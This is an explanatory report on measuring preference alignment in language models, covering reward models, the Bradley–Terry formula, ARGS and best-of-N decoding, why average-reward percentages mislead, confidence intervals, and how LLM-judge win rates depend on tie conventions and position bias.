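# Reward-model scores as a measure of preference alignment, and how they relate to win rates and coherence

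## Three ways to score whether a model gives people what they prefer

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) and writes by picking one token after another. Preference alignment means changing the model, or how it picks tokens, so that people would choose its responses over the alternatives. Researchers often report three numbers to show that this worked. The average reward is the mean score that a second, specially trained model gives the responses. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response. A coherence score estimates whether a response fits its prompt or holds together as text. Coherence here is a quality of writing, though philosophers and economists also use the word for the logical consistency of a set of preferences. In this report, a policy is a language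 model together with its way of picking tokens, and the base model is the policy before the alignment method being tested is applied.

Preferences matter because most requests have no single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2026), illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which Lambert requested from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o in February 2025. In one, the fish chases sunlight around its bowl; the other plays on the saying that goldfish have a three-second memory. Neither poem is wrong, but most readers could say which they like better. Lambert also notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

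### From choices to a reward model

The basic data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response somebody chose. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to read a Reddit post with two summaries and pick the better one for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They released 64,832 such comparisons. The choices were noisy even under close supervision. On a subset of the comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

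A choice is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response may be wrong, as long as it is less wrong than the other one. Some projects let labelers mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but most then keep only which response was preferred. Many datasets now use a strong language model instead of a person to choose, mainly because human labels are expensive.

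A reward model turns these choices into a scale. Engineers take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number, so that the model reads a prompt with a response and returns a reward, r. To connect rewards with choices they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical assumption about contests. It gives each response a hidden strength, e^r, and takes the probability that response A beats response B to be A's share of their combined strength. That share simplifies to

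P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 0.5, an even chance. If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, then σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A lead of 3 points gives 0.95. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

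Training adjusts the model until the recorded choices look as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty, or loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen response is ahead by 1 point, the loss is 0.31. If it is behind by 1 point, the loss is 1.31. The steepness of the loss curve determines how much each pair changes the scores. It equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect, while its mistakes have a large one. The model learns the scale of its scores from the choices alone, since no response is labeled with a target score.

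The main weakness here is the assumption that every response has a place on one scale. People's preferences change over time and differ from person to person, and Lambert adds that they need not be transitive: someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained a reward model on a public dataset of 112,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. On pairs kept out of training, it gave the chosen response the higher score 74.58% of the time. That is far from perfect, but respectable if people agree on those pairs no better than they did on the Reddit summaries.

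### Putting the reward to work

Once a reward model exists, there are several ways to make a policy score well on it. The best known is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues the policy wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that high-scoring summaries became more probable. They did not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtracted a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base model and equals zero when the two are identical. The policy thus maximises

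average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base model),

where β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data. Outside that range there is little reason to trust the scores.

This objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call 1/β the reward strength and give an example in which a base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user prefers the neutral response, which has a reward of 2, while the left-leaning one has a reward of 1. At a reward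 strength of 1, the aligned policy gives the neutral response only 23% of the time. Even with a perfectly accurate reward, this user usually gets the response they like less, because the base model's probabilities still affect the result. By the same formula, a reward strength of 3 would raise the neutral share to 69%, but Wang and colleagues warn that in practice large values lead to over-steering, where the text itself degenerates.

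Decoding-time alignment makes a similar trade-off without changing the model's weights. At each token, ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, takes the k tokens that the base model rates most likely, appends each in turn to the text so far, and has the reward model score the results. It then adds w times that reward to the base model's score for the token and, in the simplest version, keeps the token with the highest total. Setting w to zero gives ordinary decoding; the main experiments used w = 1.5 and k = 10. The method needs extra computation for each token, but it lets a user swap in a different reward model without retraining the policy.

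Best-of-N is even simpler. The policy generates N complete responses to the same prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. This changes the mix of responses users see without changing the policy.

The reward-model score that guides these methods is often also used to evaluate them. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same thing, which is rate the quality of an output. Gehrmann sees breadth as the key difference, since metrics tend to be specialised while reward models tend to cover many kinds of task. Researchers also use them differently, with reward models serving to improve a policy and metrics to monitor it. In ARGS, Khanov and colleagues used the same reward model both to steer decoding and to compute the average reward of the results. A high average in that setting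 confirms that steering produced responses the reward model scores highly, but it doesn't show whether people would like them.

### The judge and the coherence metric

Asking a judge to compare responses addresses that question more directly. The judge is a person, or a language model instructed to act like one, who reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. One response comes from the policy under test and the other from an opponent, the anchor. In a widely used set of instructions, which Lambert reprints, a language-model judge is told to consider qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the responses' length and order. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the policy wins. Some papers instead report a win-tie rate, which counts ties as successes, so it is always at least as high. Both rates depend on the anchor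 and are hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it was. With GPT-4 as judge and 300 prompts, ARGS won or tied 64.33% of its comparisons against greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Against top-k sampling, which picks at random among the most likely tokens, Khanov and colleagues report 54.33% for the same method.

A coherence metric can score a response without preference data or a competing response. *Adaptive Contrastive Search* (2024), a paper on decoding methods, defines a coherent text as one that stays on topic with its prompt and avoids unnatural drift. Automatic metrics that share the name "coherence" approximate this by measuring different quantities. Khanov and colleagues convert the prompt and the response into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure how similar the two are. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compares each sentence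 of a response with the next and leaves the prompt out. *Adaptive Contrastive Search* uses the probability that a separate language model assigns to the response, given the prompt. Judges may also weigh coherence. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes it as one of four criteria in the instructions for a GPT-4 judge of summaries.

### One prompt, three responses

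An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. A user writes, "The leaves on my basil plant are turning yellow. What should I do?" Here are three possible responses.

- The good response reads: "The usual cause is too much water. Let the top of the soil dry out before you water again, and check that the pot drains. If that doesn't help, move the plant somewhere sunnier."
- The padded response contains the same advice. Before it come a compliment on the user's interest in herbs and a paragraph on basil in Italian cooking; after it come nine unlikely causes and an offer of further help.
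- The repetitive response reads: "The leaves on your basil plant are turning yellow. If the leaves on your basil plant are turning yellow, your basil plant has yellow leaves. The leaves on your basil plant are turning yellow."

All the scores below are illustrative. The coherence score used here compares the response with the prompt and has a maximum of 1.

| Response | Reward score | Judge's verdict | Coherence score |
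|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0 | Beats both others | 0.62 |
| Padded | 3.0 | Loses to the good one, beats the repetitive one | 0.48 |
| Repetitive | −1.0 | Loses to both others | 0.91 |

Each measure ranks a different response first. The padded response scores 1 point of reward above the good one, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 73% chance of winning their comparison, but the judge picks the good one. One such verdict is only weak evidence of a mismatch between the reward scores and the judge's preferences, since the formula still gives the good response a 27% chance. The evidence would be stronger if the judge rejected padding on prompt after prompt. If the judge did so every time and the scores stayed the same, a policy that always pads would have a higher average reward than one that always answers in the good style (3.0 against 2.0), but a win rate of zero against it. Best-of-N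 with these three candidates would give the user the padded response.

The padded row has a basis in research. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference data, so a reward model can learn to use length as a stand-in for quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes reward models that often give long responses high scores whether or not those responses are helpful.

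But some reward models penalise length instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing each wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or deliberately wordy (477 words). All five showed some length-related bias. An older model usually scored correct answers above wrong ones when the correct answers were wordy, but did no better than chance when they were of normal length. Several newer models, whose makers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised wordiness and even scored some concise wrong answers above wordy correct ones. One of those models might well rank the padded response second to last, as the judge did.

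Real models also produce text like the repetitive response. In a sample that Khanov and colleagues print, greedy decoding answers a question about Christmas lights by asking three times how many strings of lights the user wants to connect. Repetitive text can also score high on coherence. A metric that compares the response with the prompt rewards closeness in meaning, so a word-for-word copy of the prompt would get the maximum score. In *A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023) report that one combination of model and decoding method continued news articles so repetitively that its diversity score, which falls as word sequences recur, was 0.03, against 0.92 for human writing. Its coherence score was 0.65, the same as for the human text.

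An invented table can show that the three measures can disagree, but we need evidence to know how often they do. Do reward and win rate rank policies in the same order on ordinary responses? When do their rankings differ, and does optimising a policy against the reward make them differ? What does a coherence score add if it can rank the worst response first?

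## How an average reward score is produced and what its numbers mean

To compute an average reward, a researcher collects a set of test prompts, has the policy write a response to each one, runs every prompt and response through the reward model, and takes the mean of the scores. For n prompts x₁ to xₙ with responses y₁ to yₙ,

average reward = (1/n) × [r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(xₙ, yₙ)].

The average reward score depends on the prompts, the maximum response length, how the policy picks tokens, and the reward model that does the scoring. If the policy picks tokens at random, a second run under identical conditions gives a slightly different average.

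### The ARGS experiments

In their experiments with ARGS, the decoding-time method from the previous section, Khanov and colleagues reported the average reward together with a diversity score and a coherence score. Later papers on decoding-time alignment report the same three scores, including *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* by Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) and a paper by Wang and colleagues (2026). The language models in the ARGS experiments are now old and small, so the results are mostly useful as an example of how to read such scores.

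The policy was LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. Khanov and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of response pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained the reward model from the fine-tuned policy, reaching the 74.58% accuracy reported in the previous section. For the evaluation, the policy answered prompts from the dataset's test set, with each answer limited to 128 tokens.

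Written as a formula, the score that ARGS gives a candidate token v is

s(v) = LM(v) + w × r(text so far, followed by v),

where LM(v) is the base model's own score for the token. Take two possible first words of a response, with invented numbers. The base model scores "Sorry" at 12.0 and "Check" at 11.4, while the reward model gives them 1.0 and 1.3. With w = 1.5 the totals are 13.5 and 13.35, so "Sorry" narrowly stays ahead. A larger w would turn the order round.

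The table below gives the results for the fine-tuned policy. Nucleus sampling picks at random from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, and contrastive search penalises tokens that resemble the text so far. The diversity score is calculated by dividing the number of distinct two-word sequences in the response by the total number of two-word sequences, doing the same for three-word and four-word sequences, and multiplying the three results. The last column gives the win-tie rates with GPT-4 as judge.

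| Decoding method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence | Win-tie rate of ARGS against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.732 | 0.619 | 0.544 | 64.33% |
| Top-k sampling | 5.476 | 0.783 | 0.551 | 54.33% |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.117 | 0.813 | 0.542 | 55.33% |
| Contrastive search | 5.245 | 0.824 | 0.470 | 62.00% |
| ARGS | 6.872 | 0.670 | 0.526 | – |
| ARGS, random choice of token | 6.558 | 0.772 | 0.525 | – |

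ARGS has the highest average reward by a clear margin, and the abstract reports a 19.56% gain over greedy decoding. It does less well on the other two scores. Its text is more varied than that of greedy decoding but less varied than that of the other three methods, and its coherence is slightly lower than that of greedy decoding and both sampling methods. A larger reward lead also doesn't always come with a higher win-tie rate, since ARGS has both its smallest reward lead and its highest win-tie rate against greedy decoding.

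When Khanov and colleagues increased w, the average reward rose to a peak and then fell. Coherence stayed close to the greedy baseline at w = 0.5 and w = 1 and dropped when w became too large. They guess that a large w favours tokens with an immediate reward at the expense of the response as a whole. A fall in the score can therefore be a sign of over-steering, at least when the text gets bad enough. Using 10 or 40 candidate tokens (k) gave similar results.

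A second set of experiments used the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) dataset, which consists of Reddit questions with pairs of answers, and OPT, another family of small models from Meta. Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with two ways of training the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that much of the early work on preference alignment used, trains the policy against a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

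| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

Khanov and colleagues call the rewards of ARGS and PPO comparable and emphasize that ARGS leads on the other two scores. GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as PPO on 72.33% of prompts, although their rewards differ by only 0.10. The DPO policy's text is very repetitive, with a diversity of 0.096, but its average reward is only 0.33 below the best.

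### When the reward model scores its own choices

Khanov and colleagues used one reward model to steer ARGS and score its responses. They also used it to choose the settings w and k, picking the values that gave the best average reward on validation data. Wang and colleagues likewise used one reward model to guide decoding and to compute their main results.

This inflates the average. Suppose a reward model's score is the response's true quality plus an error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If a policy writes ten responses of equal quality, best-of-N returns the one with the highest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the highest of ten is 1.54 points on average. The researcher would report a gain of about 1.5 points over the base model, even though the responses would be no better. ARGS selects among ten candidates at every token,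 so errors have many more chances to build up.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds. They combined five seeds for pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, with five for the later training on preferences. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The smallest ones for summarisation, for example, averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The researchers then used one reward model to choose the best of N responses and scored that response with the others. The model used to choose gave the highest scores. Models from the same pretraining run gave lower scores, and those from other pretraining runs gave much lower ones. The gap remained with larger reward models.

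So we can't use accuracy on held-out pairs to judge how far to trust a reward model on responses selected using its own scores. The comparison with DPO is also affected, because ARGS and PPO both directly optimized for the OPT reward model's score, while DPO did not. DPO's lower score may partly reflect lower-quality responses and partly the lack of this optimization, and we can't separate the two from the table.

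The usual remedy is a held-out reward model, one that had no part in training or steering the policy. Khanov and colleagues come close to this in one of their SHP experiments. They steered OPT policies with either a 125-million-parameter or a 350-million-parameter reward model, and scored every response with the larger one. Steering with the smaller model still beat greedy decoding, so the gain carries over to a scorer that took no part in the decoding. Both reward models learned from the same dataset, though, so they may make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues kept a larger reward model for evaluation only. Because it too had learned from the same preference data, they added a language-model judge that had not. Wang and colleagues include a check in which one reward model guides the decoding and another scores the result.

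Researchers describe the metric differently. Khanov and colleagues write that a higher average reward means closer alignment with attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* defines it more modestly, as alignment "with the reward function", and only this narrower claim is justified when the steering model is also the scorer.

### Why the zero point is arbitrary

A held-out scorer removes one problem, but the numbers have another, which comes from the way reward models learn. Adding one constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged, as the previous section noted, and the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Pick any number c(x) for each prompt x, and add it to the reward of every response to that prompt. The predicted preference between responses A and B becomes

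σ([r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

which is what it was before. The training loss doesn't change either, so the preference data give no reason to favour one choice of c(x) over another. A trained reward model does end up with some particular values, but they are a by-product of its architecture and training run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, draws the conclusion that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

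The shift has no effect on the aligned policy either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. This is because the shift multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Best-of-N also picks the same response, since all N scores change by the same amount. In the example with "Sorry" and "Check", adding 5 to both rewards raises the totals to 21.0 and 20.85, which changes the reported average but leaves "Sorry" ahead by 0.15.

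A percentage gain therefore has no meaning, because it divides by a baseline whose distance from zero is arbitrary. Here is the ARGS result with the same constant added to every score:

| Added to every score | Greedy | ARGS | Difference | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.732 | 6.872 | 1.140 | +19.9% |
| −5 | 0.732 | 1.872 | 1.140 | +156% |
| −6 | −0.268 | 0.872 | 1.140 | −425% |
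| +100 | 105.732 | 106.872 | 1.140 | +1.1% |

All four rows describe the same responses and the same reward model, as far as preferences go. (The published figure of 19.56% implies a baseline of about 5.75 instead of 5.732, and the appendix of the ARGS paper puts the gain at 18%. These discrepancies are tiny next to the effect of moving the zero.)

Percentages can also put results in the wrong order. When Khanov and colleagues repeated their experiment on LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning, ARGS raised the average score from 3.981 to 5.026. This gain of 1.045 points is smaller than the 1.140 points gained on the fine-tuned model, but it is larger as a percentage (26% against 20%).

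Percentage improvements in average reward are even harder to interpret when scores are negative. Kanai and colleagues compared AISP, their decoding-time method, with best-of-N in twelve setups, and every average reward was negative. They describe the largest improvement as about 40%, which refers to a rise from −2.38 to −1.39. Adding 3 to every score would make the same rise 160%, and adding 10 would make it 13%. When GPT-4 compared the two methods in that setup, it preferred AISP 51.3% of the time and best-of-N 42.0%, a smaller advantage than "40%" suggests. In a case from Wang and colleagues, ARGS raises the average from −0.24 to 1.87, but the usual formula gives the change as −879% because the starting score is negative.

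### Which comparisons survive

The difference between two policies' average scores doesn't depend on c(x) if both policies answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores them. The difference is the mean of r(x, A) − r(x, B) over the prompts, and c(x) cancels within each term. This is why the third number is the same in every row of the table above.

If the policies answer different prompts, c(x) no longer cancels. The difference between their average scores then includes the average of c(x) on one set of prompts minus its average on the other, which the training data doesn't determine. If a policy averages 3.1 on cooking questions and 1.8 on legal ones, it may be worse at law, or the reward model may give lower scores to all legal answers, and we can't tell which from the averages alone.

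Comparisons across reward models fail for the same reason. On HH-RLHF prompts, Khanov and colleagues report 5.73 for their policy, a LLaMA model from 2023, before steering. Wang and colleagues report 2.76 for Qwen3-8B, using a reward model built on Qwen, and −0.24 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, using one built on Llama. Each score is on a different scale with a different zero, so the higher number doesn't mean that the 2023 model is better than the two newer ones.

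Adding a penalty to the training loss can set where zero falls on a reward model's scale. Eisenstein and colleagues did this because they combined several reward models by, for instance, taking the median of their scores, which makes no sense if each model has its own c(x). Their penalty grows with the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected), which pulls the two rewards in each pair towards opposite values. Zero then lies about midway between the scores of the responses that people compared for that kind of prompt. This makes scores easier to combine, though the zero still depends on how good those responses happened to be. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic or factually correct, don't have the problem of an arbitrary zero.

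Another option is to ask people to compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that cross-prompt comparisons can produce better reward models. These comparisons would also link the scores for different prompts, leaving only a single constant for the whole scale undetermined. It is unclear, however, whether people can sensibly judge a recipe to be better than a piece of legal advice.

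### What a point of reward means

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant keeps the order of responses but changes the predicted preferences. A lead of 1 point predicts a win 73% of the time. If all the scores are doubled, the lead becomes 2 points, which predicts a win 88% of the time. The preference data therefore determine the scale of the scores, though not their zero point.

Sun and colleagues show where the scale comes from. Assume that each response has a fixed value, and that each annotator perceives this value with a personal bias. If the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution with spread b, the probability of preferring A to B is

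σ((value of A − value of B) / b).

A reward model can't estimate b separately, so it learns the values already divided by b. Reward is therefore measured in units of annotator disagreement. When annotators largely agree, b is small and a modest difference in quality becomes a large gap in reward. On matters of taste, b is larger and the same difference might be only a fraction of a point. This is another reason not to compare a gain of 1.14 on one reward model with a gain of 1.14 on another.

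Scale also matters during decoding, because ARGS multiplies the reward by w before adding it to the base model's score. If the rewards for "Sorry" and "Check" double to 2.0 and 2.6 and w stays at 1.5, the totals become 15.0 and 15.3, so "Check" now has the higher total. A value of w therefore means little unless the reward model is also known. *LLMdoctor* (2026), a paper on another decoding-time method, ran ARGS as a baseline with w = 1.5 on HH-RLHF but had to cut w to 0.4 in experiments where a small model guides a larger one, because the text would otherwise have become incoherent. The reward scale is probably not the only reason, since the policies also differed, but the change shows that a value of w that works in one setup may not work in another.

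Best-of-N chooses the same response under any transformation of the scores that preserves their order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get this order right for optimisation. They propose training reward models as ordinary classifiers, which aim at the right order without the Bradley–Terry formula. An average of such scores is harder to interpret, because equal differences in score need not mean equal differences in preference.

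Researchers sometimes rescale rewards to a fixed range to make them easier to handle. One common method, min-max scaling, subtracts the lowest score from each reward and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. A single extreme score can distort the results. For example, rewards of −20, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.91, 0.96 and 1, which makes the top three almost equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why min-max scaling gave uneven results in their experiments.

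### What the mean leaves out

Reward models have no built-in upper or lower limit on their scores, so a few extreme scores, such as those for broken responses, can move the average a long way. If one policy scores 2 on every prompt and another scores 3 on nine prompts in ten and −7 on the tenth, both average 2. The mean doesn't show that the second policy usually gives the better response but fails badly on a tenth of the prompts. A histogram would show this difference, as would the median reported with the lowest tenth of the scores.

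Some very low scores may also be partly due to the reward model. ARGS uses the reward model to score unfinished text, although the model was trained on complete responses. Kanai and colleagues attribute ARGS's poor results in their tests to this mismatch. In one setup, ARGS averaged −11.97, compared with −1.78 for best-of-N with 1,024 candidates. They suggest that a reward model built to score individual tokens would suit ARGS better, but such models generally need extra training. In all four of Wang and colleagues' setups, however, ARGS averaged a higher score than the base policy. Its success evidently depends a good deal on the reward model and the tuning.

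### Reporting the difference

A reward gap could be due to chance, because a test set is a sample of the prompts that users might send, and another sample would have given a different mean. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argues that evaluations are experiments, and that researchers have largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments.

The right way to compare two policies' rewards is to take the difference on each prompt. Some prompts get high scores whatever the response, so the two policies' scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two policies answer the same 300 prompts, each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, and policy A's average is 0.20 higher. If we treat the two sets of scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(2²/300 + 2²/300) = 0.16 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.52, so the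 gap could easily be noise. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 1.26. The standard error is then 0.07 and the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.34, which excludes zero.

The arbitrary constants c(x) add to the spread of scores across prompts, which widens the unpaired interval. Another advantage of pairing is that these constants cancel in the paired differences, so they affect neither the average difference nor the paired interval.

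An error bar therefore applies to a comparison, not to a single policy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point about leaderboards, where in general no single error bar per model works for every comparison. Repeated runs don't replace the paired analysis. Kanai and colleagues give standard deviations over three trials, mostly between 0.02 and 0.05 for the sampling methods. These measure how much the mean varies when the policy writes new responses, but not how much it would vary with new prompts. If a test set contains several versions of one prompt, the versions are not independent evidence, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions along with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

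The ARGS tables don't include confidence intervals. This hardly matters for the main result, since a gap of 1.14 would be almost five standard errors even on 300 prompts whose differences had a standard deviation of 4. It matters more for the 0.10-point gap between ARGS and PPO. On 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 1.5 in the per-prompt differences would give an interval from 0.01 to 0.19, and a standard deviation of 2 would give one from −0.02 to 0.22. The paper doesn't report this standard deviation, so we can't tell whether ARGS scored higher than PPO by more than chance.

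Gaps between neighbours in close rankings are often not statistically significant. Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models on a knowledge test and found that this was true of three of the eight gaps. *evalci*, the paper's software library for such comparisons, reports the difference, its 95% interval, the result of a paired test and the number of items on a single line. A comparison of average rewards should also name the scorer, for example, "On 300 shared prompts, policy A scored 0.20 points above policy B (95% interval 0.06 to 0.34) according to reward model M, which was not used to train or steer either policy."

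## How a judge's win rate is produced

A win rate counts comparisons won and lost, so it has no arbitrary zero or scale. But researchers have to settle several details before they can count, and depending on their choices, the same set of verdicts can give a win rate of 40% or 70%.

### From two responses to a verdict

A researcher starts by choosing test prompts and an anchor, the opponent each policy is compared against. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval 2, a widely used benchmark with 805 fixed instructions and GPT-4 Turbo as the anchor. Weak policies all have win rates near zero against such a strong opponent. Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, wins only 2.6% of its comparisons. Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with much closer opponents, which were the same LLaMA model with other ways of choosing tokens.

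Some researchers ask the judge to name the winner, with or without the option of a tie. Khanov and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 to score each response from 1 to 10, based on helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and insightfulness. The response with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge outputs a probability that the policy's response is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities over the 805 instructions.

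Judges often favour a response because it comes first, or because it comes second. Khanov and colleagues randomised the order so that neither policy gains from this on average, but randomising also pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose a judge decides by position alone on 30% of pairs and prefers the policy's response on 70% of the others. With a random order, the policy wins 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64% of pairs.

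The alternative is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. This doubles the cost but shows which verdicts depend on position. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this method, recording a win only if the judge prefers the same response in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties.

### Counting ties

Let W, L and T be the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and let N be their total. The usual formulas are:

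- strict win rate = W / N
- win-tie rate = (W + T) / N
- win rate with ties as half = (W + T/2) / N
- win rate without ties = W / (W + L)

If the judge saw both orders, the researcher also has to decide whether to count contradictory verdicts as ties or exclude them from N. In an invented test with 300 prompts, the judge prefers the policy in both orders on 120 prompts, prefers the anchor in both orders on 90, declares a tie both times on 30, and contradicts itself on 60.

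| Convention | Policy | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Strict wins, contradictions as ties | 40% | 30% |
| Win-tie, contradictions as ties | 70% | 60% |
| Ties as half, contradictions as ties | 55% | 45% |
| Strict wins, contradictions discarded | 50% | 37.5% |
| Ties as half, contradictions discarded | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Ties and contradictions both discarded | 57.1% | 42.9% |

The policy is ahead in every row, but a 50% win rate means the two sides are even only when ties count as half a win or are excluded. Under the win-tie convention, both sides score well above 50%, so reporting only the policy's rate makes its lead look larger than it is.

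*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted ties as half, then repeated the analysis without them, and its ranking of models hardly changed. This suggests that the choice between those two conventions matters little, but it doesn't show how using a win-tie rate would affect the ranking. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties would let readers calculate whichever rate they want.

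### What a win-tie rate of 64.33% can mean

The best-known result for ARGS, a win-tie rate of 64.33% against greedy decoding, corresponds to 193 of 300 prompts. The standard error is √(0.6433 × 0.3567 / 300) = 0.028, so the 95% interval is about 58.9% to 69.8%. Because a win-tie rate includes ties, two equally good policies can both score above 50%. If 30% of the comparisons were ties, each would win 35% and have a win-tie rate of 65%, slightly more than ARGS got.

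We do know that ARGS lost 107 comparisons, since every other comparison was a win or a tie. The rest depends on the number of ties:

| Share of ties | ARGS wins | ARGS losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 193 | 107 |
| 17% | 142 | 107 |
| 28.7% | 107 | 107 |
| 35% | 88 | 107 |

A win-tie rate of p corresponds to equal numbers of wins and losses when the share of ties is 2p − 1. ARGS scored 54.33% against top-k sampling, which would be an even result if 8.7% of prompts were ties.

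The tie rates of 17% and 35% come from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025). They had judges score responses one at a time from 1 to 9, and took each judge's most probable score. GPT-4o gave both responses the same score on 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B on 35%. In the ARGS evaluation, GPT-4 saw both responses together, so its tie rate may have been different. If it was 17%, ARGS's lead in wins over losses would be 11.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 21.9. If it was 35%, ARGS would be behind. We can't determine from the win-tie rate which of these tie rates is closer to GPT-4's.

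### How judges go wrong

A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes consistently. Position bias is the easiest such mistake to measure, because swapping two responses can't change which one is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Tossing a coin would give 50%. The summaries were very similar and nearly equal in length, which made it easier for position to affect the choice.

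Position bias is smaller on more varied responses. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons with human verdicts. The share of wins for one position differed from 50% by as little as 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and as much as 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, so running it again would not have exposed the bias.

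A judge with little position bias on one task may have a lot on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench, but in the summary comparisons of *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected its answer on 908 pairs, and on 794 of those it picked whichever summary came second.

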